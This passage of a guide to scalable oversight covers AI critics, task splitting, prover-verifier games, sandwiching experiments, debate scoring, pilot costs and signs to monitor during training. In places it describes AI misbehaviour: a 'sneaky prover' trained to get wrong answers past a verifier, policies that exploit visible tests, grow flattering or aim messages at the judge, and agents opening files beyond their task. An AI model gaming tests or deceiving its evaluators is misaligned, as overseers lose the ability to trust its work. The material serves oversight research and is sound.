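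Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes that models make. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. These bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the ones contractors had caught in their normal work. Bugs from normal work are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed, so a pilot should include both kinds.

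Some questions are too broad for any one expert. Suppose an AI system chooses among ten possible diagnoses, and each specialist can only rule out one in her own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate the system's accuracy from labels of this kind. In the simplest case, the specialist rules out one of the nine wrong diagnoses at random, so when the system is wrong, there is a one-in-nine chance that it chose the diagnosis she ruled out. If the system chooses the ruled-out diagnosis in 4% of all cases, it is wrong in about 9 × 4% = 36% of all cases. A developer can use this estimate to check whether training has made the system worse, but the labels identify only some of the wrong answers.

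A judge's average accuracy can hide the most useful result, which is where the judge needs help. Judges who are right 60% of the time overall may be right on 90% of short summaries and 30% of long ones. They need no help with the short ones, but their errors on the long ones are systematic, so more comparisons would not correct them.

### Giving the judge a critic

The simplest way to help evaluators is to give them a list of possible flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to criticise summaries that covered one topic from a longer text. Labellers listed as many flaws as they could, either alone or after seeing up to eight of the model's criticisms. With the criticisms, they found about 50% more flaws and needed little extra time.

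Some of the extra flaws could have been false alarms, so the researchers also tested summaries that people had written with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found this flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, still less than half. The people who wrote these summaries considered 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they did not, so the labellers had not simply accepted everything the model suggested.

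McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to find errors in code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than they did. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews were more thorough than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

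Longer reviews caught more bugs but included more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best policy, because testing each one would have required a separate RLHF run. They also warn that a critic can introduce consistent errors of its own.

Finding more bugs doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts. Leike described a test in which people decided whether programs were correct without being able to run them. They did better on average with the critic, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A developer can rule out some unhelpful critics by first testing them on the cases with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that a critic won't help if it can't tell good work from bad better than the judge can.

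A critic can also narrow what the judge looks at. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests, based on a feasibility study, that a detailed AI critique covers a paper broadly but influences which issues human supervisors notice. Asking judges to write down their own concerns before seeing the critique should reduce this effect.

People and models can also swap roles. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people criticise a model's video captions and the model rewrites them. The critique has to explain how to fix each error, because the model uses it to write the final caption. This works when people can spot errors but would be slow to write a good caption from scratch.

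### Splitting the task

If an output is too large to judge as a whole, people can judge it in parts. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *iterated amplification* in 2018. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, models answer them, and the combined answer becomes a training target for the next model. That model can then help with harder questions. For a summary of 40 papers, the easier questions might be whether each sentence matches the paper it cites. Someone still has to decide whether the whole summary gives a balanced picture.

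*Recursive reward modelling* applies RLHF to the helper as well. For example, a person trains a model to list omissions in summaries by comparing the lists it produces, then uses the model to help judge the summaries. If the lists are also hard to judge, a second helper can assist with those. Saunders and colleagues say this approach assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the original task. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out, for example, is usually easier than finding it. McAleese and colleagues consider a critic the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they do not know when to add a second step or whether it would work.

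*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and combining those opinions gave an unreliable verdict.

The same paper shows that each extra check catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a claim must pass every check, and a false claim passes each independent check half the time while a true claim passes 95% of the time. With five checks, only 3% of false claims get through, but the judge rejects 23% of true ones. With ten checks, the judge would reject 40% of true claims. Splitting therefore helps most when each part is simple enough that people rarely get it wrong.

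### Making the answer easier to check

A developer can also train the model to write answers that people find easier to check. Leike's 45-second experiment with school mathematics used this approach, which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, describe in detail. They trained three models in repeated rounds:

- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
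- A helpful prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

Unlike in debate, the two provers never reply to each other or change roles. As training progressed, people with little time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method therefore makes a cooperative model easier to check, but people would be worse off if their model had learned to behave like the sneaky prover.

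The training also needs problems with known answers, so it suits a developer who has many of these and wants people to check similar unsolved ones. To remedy the loss of capability, Leike proposed letting the model work out its answer first and then write a version that is easy to check, but he had not tested this.

### A pilot with non-experts and experts

*Sandwiching* tests an aid on a model whose knowledge falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the aid to judge or correct the model's work without help from experts. Experts then check how well the non-experts did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early version in which the only aid was a conversation with the model. The experiment used exam questions from MMLU and reading questions from QuALITY, with five minutes for each reading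 question.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but the experiment was easier than a real pilot should be. It used existing answer keys in place of experts, and participants learned the correct answer after every question, so they could tell whether their strategy was working. They would not get that feedback in real use. The researchers also removed the best participant from each group of five, because those two people did not need the model's help. When the remaining four gave a combined answer with the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time on the exam questions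 and 88% on the reading questions.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants were less likely to be right after longer conversations with the model. They may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy currently does better than either people or the model alone, but it gives people no way to catch the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer.

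The researchers then ran two studies with harder questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both, the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so a judge who always accepted them would score 75%. In the first study, 192 people questioned a model and judged 71% of the questions correctly. Some had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

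In the second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Those who also received the model's suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Both studies used models that are now several years old. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A pilot therefore needs to compare judges with the aid, judges without it, and accepting the model's answer.

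### Whether honesty pays

A useless protocol can look good if accuracy is the only measure. Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge that believes whatever answer the model chooses. In their test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be just as accurate. But it would also believe any lie, so training on its verdicts would not reward truthful answers over lies.

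They propose measuring the reward for honesty directly. The experimenter runs each question twice, telling the model to argue for the correct answer in the first run and for a wrong answer in the second. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 in the first run and the wrong answer 0.6 in the second. The *agent score difference* is then ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29. The difference is zero for the judge who believes everything.

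Their experiments used a related score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge who ignored the arguments and 1.23 for a judge who read a single argument, which stood in for RLHF. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to mislead. The experiment was too small to rank the methods in general, but a developer can easily repeat the measurement on another task. The test assumes that a model told to lie does so about as well as one that has learned to lie. Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at the worst cases, since a good average can hide a rare but dangerous failure.

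The two tests can give different results. While the model is mostly right, always accepting its answer may be more accurate than relying on a careful judge, but it rewards lies as well as true answers. A protocol that is slightly less accurate today may therefore provide a better training signal, because training will shift the model toward whatever the judge rewards.

### How many cases to buy

If judges are right with probability *p* under one method and *q* under another, the number of cases needed for each method is roughly

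*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Using 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 64% takes about 2,300 cases per method, from 68% about 560, and from 76% about 130.

Suppose a comparison takes 3 minutes and a debate takes 12, and judges are right 60% of the time with comparisons and 68% with debates. A pilot to detect that difference needs 28 hours of comparisons and 112 hours of debates. It needs more hours if judges share questions, because they can all get the same tricky question wrong. To detect a difference of about 8 points with 90% probability, Recchia and colleagues planned for 106 people to answer 48 questions each, or 5,088 answers. At the $17.50 they paid per question, those answers would cost about $89,000 before bonuses.

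After the pilot, 100 hours of judging will buy either 2,000 comparisons or 500 debates to train on. When judges' errors are random, a rough measure of what a set of labels is worth is

number of labels × (2 × accuracy − 1)²

If 2,000 comparisons are 60% accurate, they are worth 80, while 500 debates at 68% accuracy are worth 65. The comparisons are therefore the better choice, even though they contain more mistakes. The debates would need 70% accuracy to match them. If unaided judges were right only 55% of the time, the comparisons would be worth 20 and the debates would be a much better choice.

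The formula fails when errors are systematic. It gives the same value to labels that are right 30% of the time as to labels that are right 70% of the time, but the less accurate labels are useful only to someone who knows they are usually wrong. In the earlier example, the developer could spend 50 hours on 1,000 comparisons of short summaries and 50 hours on 250 debates about long ones. Splitting the time this way is worthwhile only if debates raise accuracy on the long summaries above 50% in the pilot.

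A few hundred labels may also be too few to train a reward model, because Gao and colleagues needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. A small set of debates may be more useful for testing a model that then judges the rest.

### What to watch during training

A pilot tests judges on outputs from before training, but training will change the policy. The developer should regularly sample new outputs from the current policy, have experts review some, plant flaws in others, and check whether the judges still evaluate them correctly.

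| Source of feedback | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The model passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones | Add tests, and stop rewarding outputs that exploit the old ones |
| Human comparisons | The learned reward rises but people no longer prefer the newer outputs, or the outputs grow longer and more flattering | Return to an earlier version of the policy and collect comparisons on its recent outputs |
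| Model judge alone | The judge accepts more wrong outputs, or outputs contain messages aimed at the judge | Stop training, then change the judge or add a critic |
| Judge with a critic | Judges accept false criticisms that the developer has planted | Ask for a verdict before showing the criticism, and require evidence for each claim |
| Judgements of separate parts | Every part passes but experts reject the whole | Add a judgement of the whole output |
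| Prover-verifier game | People become slower or less accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions | Retrain the verifier on recent solutions, including sneaky ones |
| Debate | The critic wins almost every time, or the verdict depends on who speaks last | Limit the critic's length, allow a rebuttal, or change the order of speakers |

These remedies have drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their word limits kept critics from making some points clearly. If a remedy does not restore the judge's accuracy on recent outputs, the developer should stop training on that judge's verdicts.

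### A polite reply

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer complaints politely. A program can check that the reply gives the right order number and doesn't promise a larger refund than the shop allows. For politeness, the developer could take 100 good replies, have someone write a slightly rude version of each, and ask customers to choose the more polite one. If the customers are right 95 times, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and they clearly need no help judging politeness.

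In that case, plain comparisons are enough. A debate would cost four times as much and might lead customers to abandon a sound first impression. The larger risk is that customers disagree about what is polite, so the developer should spend the money saved on asking a wider range of customers. During training, the developer should watch for replies that become longer and more apologetic without being more useful.

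### A research summary

Suppose a charity wants a two-page summary of 40 studies on sleep. A program can check the quotations and many of the numbers. The most serious flaws may be omissions, which readers cannot see without reading the studies. The developer could therefore give judges some summaries that deliberately leave out an important trial or reverse its result, and measure how often the judges notice.

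If they usually miss these flaws, a critic is the first kind of help to try. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues is a reasonable guide, because most of the model's criticisms in it concerned missing coverage. The critic should have to quote the study it refers to, and a program should check that the quotation appears there. Separate judges can check individual studies, while one judge decides whether the whole is balanced. A full debate is worth testing if the critic often quotes accurately but out of context, because the proposer can then supply the missing context.

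### A long coding job

Suppose a clinic asks an AI agent to move its booking system to a new database, and the agent works for a day and changes hundreds of files. Tests can check that old bookings survive and that two patients can't book the same slot. The developer should keep some of these tests hidden from the agent. Permissions and automatic logs can show whether the agent opened files it had no reason to open. But the tests won't cover every security flaw, and the clinic may not have explained everything it wants.

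*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies people in the clinic's position, who can neither describe exactly what they want nor verify the software they receive. It recommends measuring how close the result under their supervision comes to the result under expert supervision. To apply this, the clinic would have staff guide the agent through a smaller migration and then pay engineers to inspect the result.

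A critic can help if it has to point to a specific line and supply an input that makes the program fail, because the judge can then run that input. But the evidence for critics is weaker here. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT mostly on short pieces of code and did not study bugs spanning many lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI-written code, and no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols of this kind in production.

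The developer can train on the tests and on the criticisms that a failing input confirms. If the developer finds no affordable aid in the pilot that makes judges reliable on the rest, such as whether the design will be safe to maintain, they should leave that part out of the reward and have engineers review it before the clinic uses the system.
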